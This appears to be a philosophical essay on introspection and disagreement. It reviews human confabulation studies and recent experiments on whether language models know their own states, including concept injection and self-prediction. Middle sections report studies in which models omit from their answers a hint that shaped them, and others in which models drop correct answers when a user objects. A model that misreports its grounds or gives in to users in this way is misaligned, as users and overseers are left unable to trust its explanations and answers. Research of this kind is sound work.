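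A person disputing a restaurant bill is in a better position to know his own mind than most of these participants, because he has just stated his answer, he cares about it, and a friend is contradicting it. Nisbett and Wilson themselves think that people know their own sensations, evaluations and plans better than observers do. The experiments give little reason to doubt that the diner knows he believes the share is $43, though he may be less sure what he thinks about a moral question he has never considered.

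### Anger, images and the edge of vision

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people make mistakes even about what they are currently experiencing. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2007), he writes that we are "not simply fallible at the margins but broadly inept". When his wife says he seems angry about having to do the dishes again, he thinks carefully and denies it. But he says he is usually wrong, because she reads his face better than he introspects.

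Another of Schwitzgebel's cases concerns vision. Most people say they see a fairly wide area clearly at any moment, perhaps a square foot of their desk. But the eye detects shape and colour precisely only in an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. If you look straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side, you have to move it almost to the centre before you can tell a jack from a queen. Schwitzgebel suggests that people overestimate the clear area because they look directly at whatever they wonder about, and so always find it clear.

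Sceptics make a similar argument about mental images. People differ in how vivid they say their images are, but these reports don't seem to predict how well they do on tasks that should require imagery. Either the reports are wrong, or the tasks depend less on imagery than they appear to.

Peels (2016), in *The empirical case against introspection*, replies that the experiments sceptics rely on either aren't about introspection or don't show that it is unreliable. *Introspective Insecurity* also finds that Schwitzgebel's argument falls short of its aims, and suggests why some experiences may be harder to introspect than others. Schwitzgebel's anger example shows how hard the issue is to settle, since it assumes that his wife is right and that he felt the anger he failed to find.

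If he is right, however, people's mental states aren't luminous, and Srinivasan points out that people also couldn't claim to know their own minds better than they know the world around them. A norm that let Anna keep her belief if it still seemed to her that the grey horse won might then be harder to follow than one that depended on where she had stood.

### Reading one's own mind

Peter Carruthers offers an explanation of these errors in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). People work out what others think from their words, actions and situation. Carruthers argues that people learn their own thoughts with the same mental faculty and in much the same way. They have more evidence in their own case, because they also have their feelings, mental images and inner speech. But they still have to interpret this evidence to work out what they judge or have decided. They do this so quickly that they seem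 to be observing the thought directly.

This would explain why confabulation feels like introspection. Someone holding a photograph they apparently chose infers that they liked the face, just as an onlooker would. *Depolarizing American voters* reports on giving voters false feedback about their survey answers, and similarly suggests that the voters inferred their reasons from those answers.

The participants in Morris and colleagues' experiments did better than observers who had seen the same choices, which looks like a problem for Carruthers. He could answer that the participants remembered inner speech, such as "that kitchen is awful", which the observers couldn't hear. Morris and colleagues suggest that such explanations would be harder to sustain if researchers subtly changed how people choose, in a direction nobody would predict, and people still reported the change. Some psychologists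 who study autism hold an intermediate view, that a single faculty reads both one's own mind and other people's but accesses each in a different way.

Carruthers's view allows people privileged access to some evidence about their own minds. The diner may remember muttering the wrong total to himself, which his friend can't know. But he can misinterpret this evidence, and it may not include whatever made him careless.

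### Confidence in answers and in explanations

People often do better at judging how likely they are to be right. Morris and colleagues note that confidence ratings often accurately track the quality of people's choices. Researchers typically ask people to answer many questions and say how sure they are of each answer, then check whether they are surer when they are right.

Someone can pass this test and still be overconfident. Suppose the diner gets 80 per cent of his sums right. On average, he is 95 per cent sure of the right ones and 85 per cent sure of the wrong ones. His average confidence is therefore 93 per cent, which is too high, but his confidence in each sum still helps him tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

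People's confidence may even reflect things they can't report. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) altered people's answers to political questions in Argentina. Participants were less confident of the altered answers even when they hadn't detected the change.

Confidence in an explanation is a much worse guide. Johansson's participants sounded equally sure when explaining choices they hadn't made. Nisbett and Wilson predict that people will feel certain that something caused their choice when it is noticeable and plausible, whether or not it had any effect. Morris and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as more insightful were no better at reporting how they had chosen. People can also be confidently wrong about an outcome. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that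 people firmly rejected the face they wanted if they had reached it through the wrong movement.

None of this shows that people know exactly how confident they are. Most experiments measure confidence by people's own ratings, so they can't detect when the two differ. But small errors matter little for the Equal Weight View, because averaging the two friends' credences halves any mistake the diner makes about his own credence.

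Lackey's norm is harder to apply. If the diner feels less sure than usual, he has some reason to suspect his sum, even if he can't tell what went wrong. But in Christensen's example, neither friend feels more or less sure than usual, so the diner lacks this clue. And if he is always overconfident, he may think his belief is justified enough to keep when it isn't.

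## Experiments on how well language models know their own states

Researchers test language models for privileged access much as Nisbett and Wilson tested people. A model passes if its report about itself is more accurate than what an outsider could infer from the same text.

A model can describe itself correctly without having special access to its own states. A chatbot may correctly call itself a language model because its training data included that description, and anyone reading the conversation could say the same. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists results for and against the claim that models have such access, which it calls the privileged access hypothesis.

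The results depend on what the model is asked to report about itself. In the 17 × 24 exchange, a user might ask about its behaviour (whether it would back down if challenged), its present internal state (how strongly it favours 408 over 418), or its grounds for the answer (whether it multiplied the numbers or produced a familiar-looking number).

### Predicting their own behaviour

In the standard version of the test, from *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues asked models how they would respond in hypothetical situations. For example, they asked what the second character of a model's answer would be if it had to complete a certain sentence. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

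The researchers fine-tuned (trained further) Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. If only the examples mattered, GPT-4o should have done at least as well as Llama. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour barely helped, and its accuracy levelled off at 35.2 per cent.

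In a second experiment, the researchers changed the behaviour of the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They did not train it any further to predict itself. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time, so it was not just repeating what it had learned about itself earlier.

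Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. To predict the second character of its answer, a model may compute the answer internally and then read off the character. This would explain why the models failed on longer outputs, such as predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story, where they did no better than always guessing the most common result. The models also needed training to predict their own behaviour, since GPT-4o scored 32.6 per cent before fine-tuning, only slightly better than such guessing.

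Without this training, and on broader questions about behaviour, the advantage disappears. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how they would behave on a range of tests. When they could read a record of their own past behaviour, their predictions correlated at 0.19 with what they did. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same record, reached 0.28. The models also predicted themselves no better from their own record than from another model's, and any useful information they had came from the record, which anyone could read.

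### Word probabilities, temperature and strength of belief

A model may predict itself best without having special access to its own states. Other models differ from it in training data and design, so they may predict it less well simply because they are less like it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared models with nearly identical ones, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

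Researchers studied the probabilities that a model assigns to strings of words, internal quantities they can measure directly in open models. Given two sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, a model usually assigns a higher probability to one of them. They also asked the model which sentence was better English. If the model had privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should have matched them more closely than they matched the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

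The researchers tested 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A model's answers matched another model's probabilities better when the two models were more alike, but they matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. Even within a single model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on choosing the better of two words to continue a text, gave the same result. The models answered most of the grammatical questions correctly, so they had not simply misunderstood them.

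Another dispute concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comsa and Shanahan had a Gemini model write a short sentence about elephants and then use the sentence to judge whether its own temperature was high or low. The model judged correctly at both settings. Comsa and Shanahan counted this as a lightweight form of introspection because the temperature helped cause the accurate report.

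Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, compare this to taking a sleeping person's temperature and showing them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can then correctly say that they have a fever, but they haven't introspected. On the paper's stricter definition, a model introspects only if its way of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

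One experiment tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. After writing a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported a high temperature, and after a factual one they reported a low temperature, whatever the real setting was. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the prompt and the sentence, and neither the models' judgments of themselves nor their judgments of each other were better than chance.

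This shows how easily a model can appear to introspect, but it is weak evidence that models can't introspect. Temperature affects the choice of a word only after the network has computed the probabilities. The network has no direct record of the setting, so the model may have had nothing to introspect on.

Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues ran an experiment on strength of belief, which is closer to the subject of disagreement. They asked models questions with prompts that contradicted a fact the model knew, for example by claiming that Infiniti cars come from Fiat. They used the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, to estimate how strongly each of the two answers was present. The models then learned from examples to classify this strength as one of three levels, and their success looked like knowledge of their own beliefs.

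Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that a simple classifier could do just as well as the model itself. The classifier saw only how the network first encodes two of the names involved, before the network has processed the question. It was right about the strength of Llama 3 70B's original belief 50 per cent of the time, while the model was right 46 per cent of the time. For Gemma 3 27B the figures were 57 and 48 per cent. The classifier may have used something as simple as how common the names are. We could similarly guess that someone is surer of the capital of France than of the capital of Burkina Faso, without knowing anything about that person's mind.

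### Planted concepts

A researcher can rule out inferences from the text by changing something inside the model without changing the text. Lindsey (2026) did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by injecting concepts into the activations of Claude models.

To get a pattern that stood for a concept, he first recorded a model's activations when he asked it to tell him about a certain word, and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that he would inject "thoughts" into its network on some trials. On those trials, he added the pattern to the activations in one of the network's layers, or stages of processing. Finally, he asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. He counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, because a model that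 had already written the word could infer the injection from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and injection strength. The publicly released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. To check whether an injection simply makes a model more likely to answer yes, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. He found no increase in yes answers.

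The ability was unreliable. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 trials produced answers suggesting that it had detected the injection. The model sometimes denied having an injected thought while plainly showing its influence. With "ocean" injected, for example, it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Opus 4.1 dates from 2025, so its success rate may be a poor guide to that of later Claude models.

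Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on models whose activations anyone can study. At the most favourable layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection on 53.9 per cent of the trials with a coherent answer, and Llama 3.1 405B on 31.7 per cent. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, though only 30 such trials were run for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

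The models were much worse at naming the concept. Even at the best layers, Qwen named it correctly on only 13.9 per cent of trials and Llama on 12.9 per cent. About three-quarters of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". If the model had partly detected the concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "river" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people invent plausible causes for what they do.

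Their controls also show that a simple yes needs careful interpretation. At many layers, Qwen with an injected thought was as likely to report that another model had received a thought as that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better layers and at a high injection strength, it answered yes 29 per cent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. It reported an injected thought more often than that, so its tendency to agree with odd suggestions doesn't explain the whole effect.

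*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B comes to report an injected pattern. Some parts of the network promote the answer "no" by default. An injected pattern activates other parts, which suppress these, and the model then reports an injection. The researchers found no such mechanism in the base version of Gemma, which has not been trained as an assistant. That version reported an injection on about 40 per cent of trials whether or not there was one.

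The default "no" seems to hide some of what the model can detect. Companies train assistants to refuse certain requests, and this may also teach them to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the pattern of activity associated with refusal, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. Training models specifically to detect injections can raise the rate further. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), Rivera and Africa trained Qwen2.5-32B this way, and it caught 95.5 per cent of injections without a false alarm. A low score on such a test may therefore reflect how a company trained its model to talk about itself more than what the model can detect.

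### Strange thoughts and strange prompts

Singh and colleagues accept that the injection experiments test privileged access, since nobody could detect an injection by reading the prompt, but they question what the models detect. In Lindsey's design, only the trials with an injection are unusual, so a model that reacts to anything unusual will do as well as one that monitors its own activations.

They separated the two possibilities by adding trials with no injection, in which they filled the prompt with instructions to be obsessed with a concept. When Gemma 3 27B had to choose between an injected thought and no injection, it reported an injected thought on 10.9 per cent of the real injections and 48.5 per cent of the obsessive prompts. This is weaker evidence against the model's self-knowledge than it seems, because a prompt that demands constant talk of olives does put the concept of olives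 into the model's processing, and the model had no better option to choose.

The researchers then asked models whether a thought had been injected, the prompt had been manipulated, or neither. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B attributed 40.2 per cent of the real injections to an injection and 37.6 per cent to the prompt. It detected a manipulation on most of these trials but could barely identify which kind. Every model that had passed the two-way test failed this three-way test.

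Singh and colleagues also have a conceptual objection, which would apply even to a model that passed. They hold that introspection in the strong sense requires a representation of the model's own processing, and they don't think accurate reports alone can show that a model has one. For example, a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain internal number exceeds a threshold might detect injections very reliably, but it would be strange to say that it thinks about its own states.

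This requires more than privileged access. A crude alarm inside the model could detect injections that no reader of the conversation could, but it would give the model very little information.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested whether models that process both images and text could tell a concept injected into their activations from something in a picture. Gemma 3 27B detected the injection and named the concept, without reporting it as visible, on 34.7 per cent of trials. It gave false alarms on 0.3 per cent of 972 trials without an injection. So it can sometimes distinguish what is in its input from what someone has added to its activations, which counts against the idea that it detects only that something is odd. But the result doesn't show that Gemma would pass the three-way test, because a picture of a dog is an ordinary input, unlike a page of obsessive instructions. Of the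 models that followed the instructions in a comparison test, only Gemma named the concept more often when asked about its thoughts than when asked for the first word that came to mind.

In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a pattern associated with pain into a model. The pattern changed the model's behaviour and was still detectable in its activations at the point where it formed its answer. The researchers could also train a model to name the state without error. Without such training, the model reported the state no more often than in matched control trials, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) stresses that a negative result like this means little unless the state is really there. In this case, the activations and the training result show that the model had the information.

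Injections are also artificial, since nobody plants concepts in a model during a normal conversation. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) studied states that occur naturally. Many current models consist partly of small subnetworks called experts, and the model selects a few of them for each word. The text doesn't show which ones it selected. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, each such layer has 256 experts, so a random guess at the top one would be right once in 256 tries. Geiping trained models to report their selection, and they learned to do this without losing other abilities. They also learned to report the entropy of their predictions, which measures how widely they spread their probability over possible next words. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to having a model report its own credence.

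These trained reports don't show what models know about their own states without such training. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), which also trained models to report internal signals, makes no claim either way about privileged access in models without this fine-tuning. It found that the parts of the network that detect anomalies also help report ordinary internal signals. The injection experiments may therefore have uncovered a mechanism that models can use for more than detecting injections.

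### What drove a choice

Even a model that could report its current activations might not know what its answer is based on. Lindsey notes that models can describe inaccurately how they calculate, so a model that answers 408 and lists the steps of long multiplication may have reached that answer in some other way.

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues studied grounds with a design similar to the human experiment on homes to rent. Singh and colleagues call their finding the most carefully controlled positive result on models' reports about themselves. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary people, for example between two refrigerators. The weights each person gave to five attributes were assigned at random. The models saw thousands of choices but never the weights, which they could not guess from common sense.

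The researchers then asked the models, in a separate conversation, how heavily they weighted each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights that drove the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. After the models were trained on examples of accurate reports, the correlations for new kinds of choice were 0.74 and 0.75.

The models couldn't have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, because they made those choices in other conversations. But an outsider could estimate a model's weights by asking it to make many choices, as the researchers did. The models may also have stored a general fact, such as that this person hates noisy refrigerators, without observing how they made any particular decision. Similarly, someone can know that they always buy the cheapest option without knowing why they made a particular purchase.

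Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, followed the same kind of training over time in Qwen3-32B. Early in training the model already chose well, with choices that correlated at 0.82 with the target weights, but the weights it reported correlated at only 0.25 with those that drove its choices. These figures later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but never became accurate about their reasons, and two of them tended to report the opposite of the truth.

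They then looked inside the networks for a difference between models that reported accurately and models that didn't. For 32 pairs of models, they measured how much a model relied on the same components to choose and to report. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, the accurate models averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. This suggests that the accurate reports came at least partly from whatever drove the choices. The measure also gives researchers a way to assess a report without knowing whether it is true, though so far only for simple preferences that researchers put into the models.

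*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether models know the grounds for their responses by asking whether a response would have been different if the prompt had differed in some way. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on such claims about themselves and about each other. Both models improved a good deal, but each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. These are small models, and the paper notes that earlier results on a similar question were mixed.

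### Hints in the reasoning and in the answer

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If this text recorded what the answer depended on, users could check a model's grounds by reading it. To test whether it does, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether it mentions the hint in its reasoning.

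*Lie to Me* (2026) compared how often models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning and in their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged it in 93.0 per cent of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. The figures were 97.8 and 3.0 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash, and 97.8 and 5.3 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A user who saw only the answers would nearly always have missed the hint's influence.

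The shoppers who chose stockings by their position seemed unaware that position mattered. These three models had the hint in their reasoning but left it out of their answers, so the omission doesn't show that they lacked the information. It doesn't show privileged access either, because anyone who can read the reasoning has the same information as the model.

A model can also mention a hint without recognising that the hint changed its answer. It might write that the user favours C, go through some chemistry, and present the chemistry as its reason. Judges find such cases hard to classify. In the same study, one scoring method counted 69.7 per cent of the reasoning texts as honest about the hint and another counted 82.6 per cent. The two methods differed most, by 43 percentage points, on hints that appealed to the user's opinion.

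Some models mention hints less readily, even in their reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention them, with mention rates as low as 25 per cent for some kinds of hint.

### Answers that a user disputes

When a user insists that 17 × 24 is 418, a model's persistence with 408 is evidence that 408 is right only if the model would have given up a wrong answer. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 sums right, and a user disputes every answer. Both models keep 72 of their 80 correct answers, but the first also keeps 18 of its 20 wrong ones, while the second keeps only 4. Of the 90 answers the first model keeps, 80 per cent are right, the same proportion as before the user objected, so the user learns nothing from its persistence. Of the 76 the second keeps, about 95 per cent are right, so the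 user has more reason to trust an answer after the model has kept it.

Many studies have counted only the correct answers that a model abandons, which makes a stubborn model look reliable. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes abandoning a correct answer when the user offers no new information from correcting a wrong answer when the user supplies evidence. Training a model not to abandon correct answers in this way may also make it worse at correcting wrong ones.

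The largest of the recent studies is Huang and Zhang's *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026). They ran about 760,000 short exchanges with eleven frontier models. In each, the model had already committed to an answer when the user objected with a scripted line. They compared the result with an otherwise identical exchange without the objection, since models sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason.

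How easily a model changed its answer depended on the kind of objection. Some objections asserted a different answer, as in "No, it's 418", and others only expressed doubt, as in "Are you sure?" The models' ranking at resisting one kind was almost unrelated to their ranking at resisting the other.

Objections had several times more effect when a model was close to the boundary between two answers. This is to be expected, since a small influence can change an answer that the model barely favours. But in the models most affected, about half of the total effect came from questions on which the model had been certain.

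The models also differed in whether they were more likely to keep correct answers than wrong ones. On questions with a true answer, one model reworked the problem and corrected its mistakes, while another abandoned correct answers without writing out any work. Huang and Zhang conclude that a single score for how often a model changes its mind can't distinguish these two behaviours.

How a model responds to an objection seems to depend heavily on whether it can work the problem out again. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that models tended to cave in when they could write little before answering, and to correct themselves when they could write more. *Not One Belief* (2026) studied short factual answers, which usually can't be worked out again the way a sum can. It found that challenges with no content made models drop correct answers but didn't lead them to repair wrong ones.

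Older and smaller models also differ widely in how often they change their answers when challenged. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) challenged three models from 2024 without giving them any reason to switch. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 38.6 per cent of the questions, Mistral 7B on 10.7 per cent and Gemma 2 9B on 0.8 per cent. These figures don't show which model, if any, was better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

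A model that corrects itself by redoing a sum has not necessarily introspected, because the user could redo the sum too. Binder and colleagues tested more directly whether a model knows how firmly it will hold to an answer. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict whether it would switch answers when asked "Are you sure?", and it was right 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, was right 76.5 per cent of the time. Llama therefore had no advantage in predicting whether it would back down, although it did predict the second character of its own responses better than GPT-4o could.

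## Whether a language model's lack of access is the general predicament

Someone could accept every failure in these experiments and still deny that any of them is unique to language models. The woman on the cold morning can't always tell whether she feels cold, and the diner can't always tell how good his reasons are. A model that can't tell whether it multiplied or guessed may share their predicament. Nobody seems to have published an argument for this view of language models that starts from Williamson's conclusion, so the following version is a reconstruction.

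1. No interesting condition is transparent to a thinker with coarse dispositions, meaning one that tends to make the same judgment in very similar cases.
2. Language models are thinkers with coarse dispositions.
3. So no disagreement norm worth discussing is transparent to a language model, just as none is transparent to a person.
4. So a language model's lack of access to its own grounds is no special defect.

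Claim 1 is Williamson's conclusion in Srinivasan's formulation. Claim 3 also relies on her later argument that anyone who could always tell what a norm requires could work out whether its triggering condition obtains. Most of the problems arise in the step from claim 3 to claim 4.

### An older argument about opaque machines

The closest published argument to this one concerns decision-making software in general. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli and colleagues worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. People are often wrong about their real motives and invent reasons afterwards, so it seems unfair to demand a complete causal account from a machine. Buckner supports a similar view with the experiments in which people defended their choice of a photograph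 they had not chosen.

In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) calls this the equal opacity argument and rejects it. Peters points out that Zerilli and colleagues start from the claim that people are often mistaken about their motives, but conclude that human decisions are never more transparent than those of AI. Claim 4 has the same weakness, because a limitation that people and language models share may be much more severe in one than in the other.

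Peters also argues that people tend to live up to the reasons they give. If a manager says she turned down an applicant for lack of experience, she then has some reason to apply the same standard to the next applicant, even if this wasn't her real motive. Her explanation therefore becomes a better guide to what she will do. Philosophers call this mindshaping. In the software Peters has in mind, a second program explains the first one's decisions. One such program, LIME, varies the input slightly, records how the output changes, and lists the features that seem to matter most, but this list doesn't constrain the first program's next decision.

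Language models are different because they write their reasons into the same conversation that they draw on for their next answer. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models write several separate passages of reasoning about the same case, and repeatedly asked for a probability after each passage. About half of the variation in a model's answers depended on which passage it had written.

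So a model's stated reasons can shape its later answers, at least within one conversation. This influence is more limited than the manager's commitment, which she can carry over to next week's interviews. It can also preserve mistakes. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) warns that a model that gives in to a user may carry the unchecked concession into later steps of its work.

### Judgments that switch at the right point

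Luminists reject claim 1, at least for feelings. Berker thinks feelings may be so closely tied to careful beliefs about them that a person can't have one without the other. This objection is much weaker for the conditions that trigger disagreement norms, such as having multiplied reliably. Multiplying reliably doesn't guarantee that a person or a model will believe they did.

Another worry is that computers can respond to an exact threshold in a way that human bodies can't. Srinivasan set aside creatures whose confidence jumps at exactly the right point, because people aren't like that. But a programmer can easily write code that prints "yes" exactly when a stored number is 50 or more. A company could have such a program read one of a model's internal numbers and add the result to the conversation.

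The program would give the model access to that number, but a disagreement norm depends on something else, such as whether the model's answer is well justified or amounts to knowledge. Nobody has found a number inside a model that records either exactly.

Models don't normally judge their own states in this way. A network turns its activations into a probability for each possible next word, and a small change in the activations generally makes only a small change in the probabilities. Suppose a model always prints the more probable answer, and the probability of "yes" rises from 49.9 to 50.1 per cent just as the condition begins to hold. The printed answer switches at the right point, although the model's tendency to answer "yes" hardly changes. The model resembles Henrietta, who was 79 per cent confident that the glass was half empty just before it was. On the confidence version of safety,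 the model's first correct "yes" isn't knowledge. A luminist who rejects that version can say that the model knows, but would have to explain why the switch comes at exactly the right point.

### Whether models have beliefs

Under Claim 2, language models are thinkers, which many people would dispute. *The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that they have beliefs or know things the way people do, but still assesses their outputs as claims to knowledge. If a customer-service model with no tracking data outputs "Your package will arrive on Tuesday," the assertion is unjustified, whatever is going on inside the model.

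We can restate the argument without mentioning beliefs. A printed answer is safe if the same process could not easily have printed an untrue one, and claim 2 then requires only that models have coarse dispositions to print answers. But the comparison with people becomes looser, because a pocket calculator has no access to its grounds either, and we wouldn't normally say it shares the predicament of the woman on the cold morning.

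Smolin and Wilder tested whether it is useful to attribute beliefs to models. They start from the philosophical view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if assuming that it has them, and that it is rational, predicts its actions well enough. They gave nine models up to 500 cases in each of three fields. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a party game was secretly the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would score higher. They answered 16 questions about each case, some about how probable the answer was and others about what to decide, such as whether to test the patient.

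Smolin and Wilder then tried to predict some of a model's answers from the others, assuming that all the answers reflected a single number, the model's degree of belief. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. The best models could also summarise their own beliefs. When they were asked directly for a probability, their answer was over 90 per cent as useful for predicting their decisions as all their other answers together.

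This gives capable models some of the access that a disagreement norm requires. To follow the Equal Weight View, a thinker needs to know its own credence, and these models can apparently report theirs by answering a question about the patient or the game. Singh and colleagues mention some philosophers who think people do much the same. On their view, people find out whether they believe it will rain by considering whether it will rain, without needing to look inward. But this method doesn't reveal a thinker's grounds. Someone who asks whether 17 × 24 is 408 does the arithmetic and learns nothing about how they first arrived at 408.

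A credence also doesn't show how firmly a thinker holds a belief. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that assigns the same probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo less stable. To measure a belief's stability, they take each other claim that the model doesn't reject and suppose it is true. The belief's stability is the proportion of these claims that leave it probable enough to count as a belief.

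Dies and colleagues estimated the stability of beliefs from the activations of 12 models in three subjects (the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words). A belief's probability typically explained less than half of the variation in its stability. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs moved more than equally probable but more stable ones when the researchers challenged them. So a model might report its credence in 408 perfectly and still be unable to tell how easily an objection would change that credence.

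### Two wordings of one question

Some sceptics think that a model's credences belong to sentences, not to their meanings. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) takes this view. It accepts that a language model would refute the view if the model's credences stayed coherent when a claim was paraphrased or translated, and if the model applied them consistently to everything the claim implies.

Smolin and Wilder's results partly address this question. They gave models the same choice in three forms. In the first, the model should act if the probability is above one third. In the second, missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm. In the third, acting is a bet that wins two points if the event occurs and loses one if it doesn't. Anyone who wants the best average result should act above one third in all three. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the choice was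 a bet, but the strongest models showed little of this effect. All the prompts concerned the same kind of decision, and the experiment did not involve translation.

The wording of a prompt used to affect a language model's performance a great deal. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of about 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model. Newer models can be less sensitive to wording. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), rewording 262 prompts produced no reliable shift in how often four models made a certain kind of choice, though an unchanged average can still hide individual answers that changed in opposite directions. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), which analysed 132,000 prompt variations, found that better-performing prompts are also less affected by changes of style.

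Borderline questions are harder. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models had to pick and rank 20 genes from the same set of borderline candidates in response to two prompts with similar meanings. A model could give almost the same list every time it saw one prompt, but a very different list when it saw the other. Someone who repeated only one of the prompts would have thought the model's judgments were stable.

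These results seem to threaten claim 2. If a model reverses its judgment when someone replaces a word with a synonym, it may have no disposition to judge very similar cases alike. Srinivasan concedes that her premise about dispositions may need refining for unlikely beliefs. She imagines Hanna, who forms a belief she had an extremely low chance of forming. Hanna may have no disposition to form the same belief in similar circumstances. A language model that chooses its words partly at random will also sometimes print an answer it was very unlikely to print.

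But such exceptions don't help a luminist. For a condition to be luminous, a thinker's judgments have to change when the condition does. A model whose judgments change with the wording, or by chance, while the condition stays the same has less self-knowledge than Williamson's argument allows. If Hanna's belief is true, it looks like a lucky guess. So claim 3 is true whether or not a model's dispositions are coarse. A model with coarse dispositions will fail near boundaries, and one without them will judge erratically and so fail elsewhere too.

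### Margins of 2 and 25

Claim 3 would be true even if a model failed to know its own state in only one case out of a billion. To compare models with people, we need to know how often and in what way each fails.

Suppose that a condition, such as having enough justification to stand firm in a disagreement, comes in degrees from 0 to 100 and obtains from 50 upward, and that cases are equally common at every point on the scale. A thinker has a margin of 2 if, whatever they judge at one level, they could easily have made the same judgment at any level up to 2 points away. When the level is 52 or higher, they can know that the condition obtains, and when it is below 48, they can know that it doesn't. This leaves 4 points out of 100 where they can't tell, so they can know in 96 per cent of cases. A thinker with a margin of 25 can't tell between 25 and 75, so they can know in only 50 per cent of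 cases.

Now imagine a thinker who decides what to report by tossing a coin, so that their reports have no connection with the scale. They are right half the time but never know. The idea of a margin does not apply to them, because even a thinker with a very wide margin can know when a case is far enough from the boundary. If we extended the scale to run from −1,000 to 1,000, a thinker with a margin of 60 could know in 94 per cent of cases, while the coin-tosser would still know in none.

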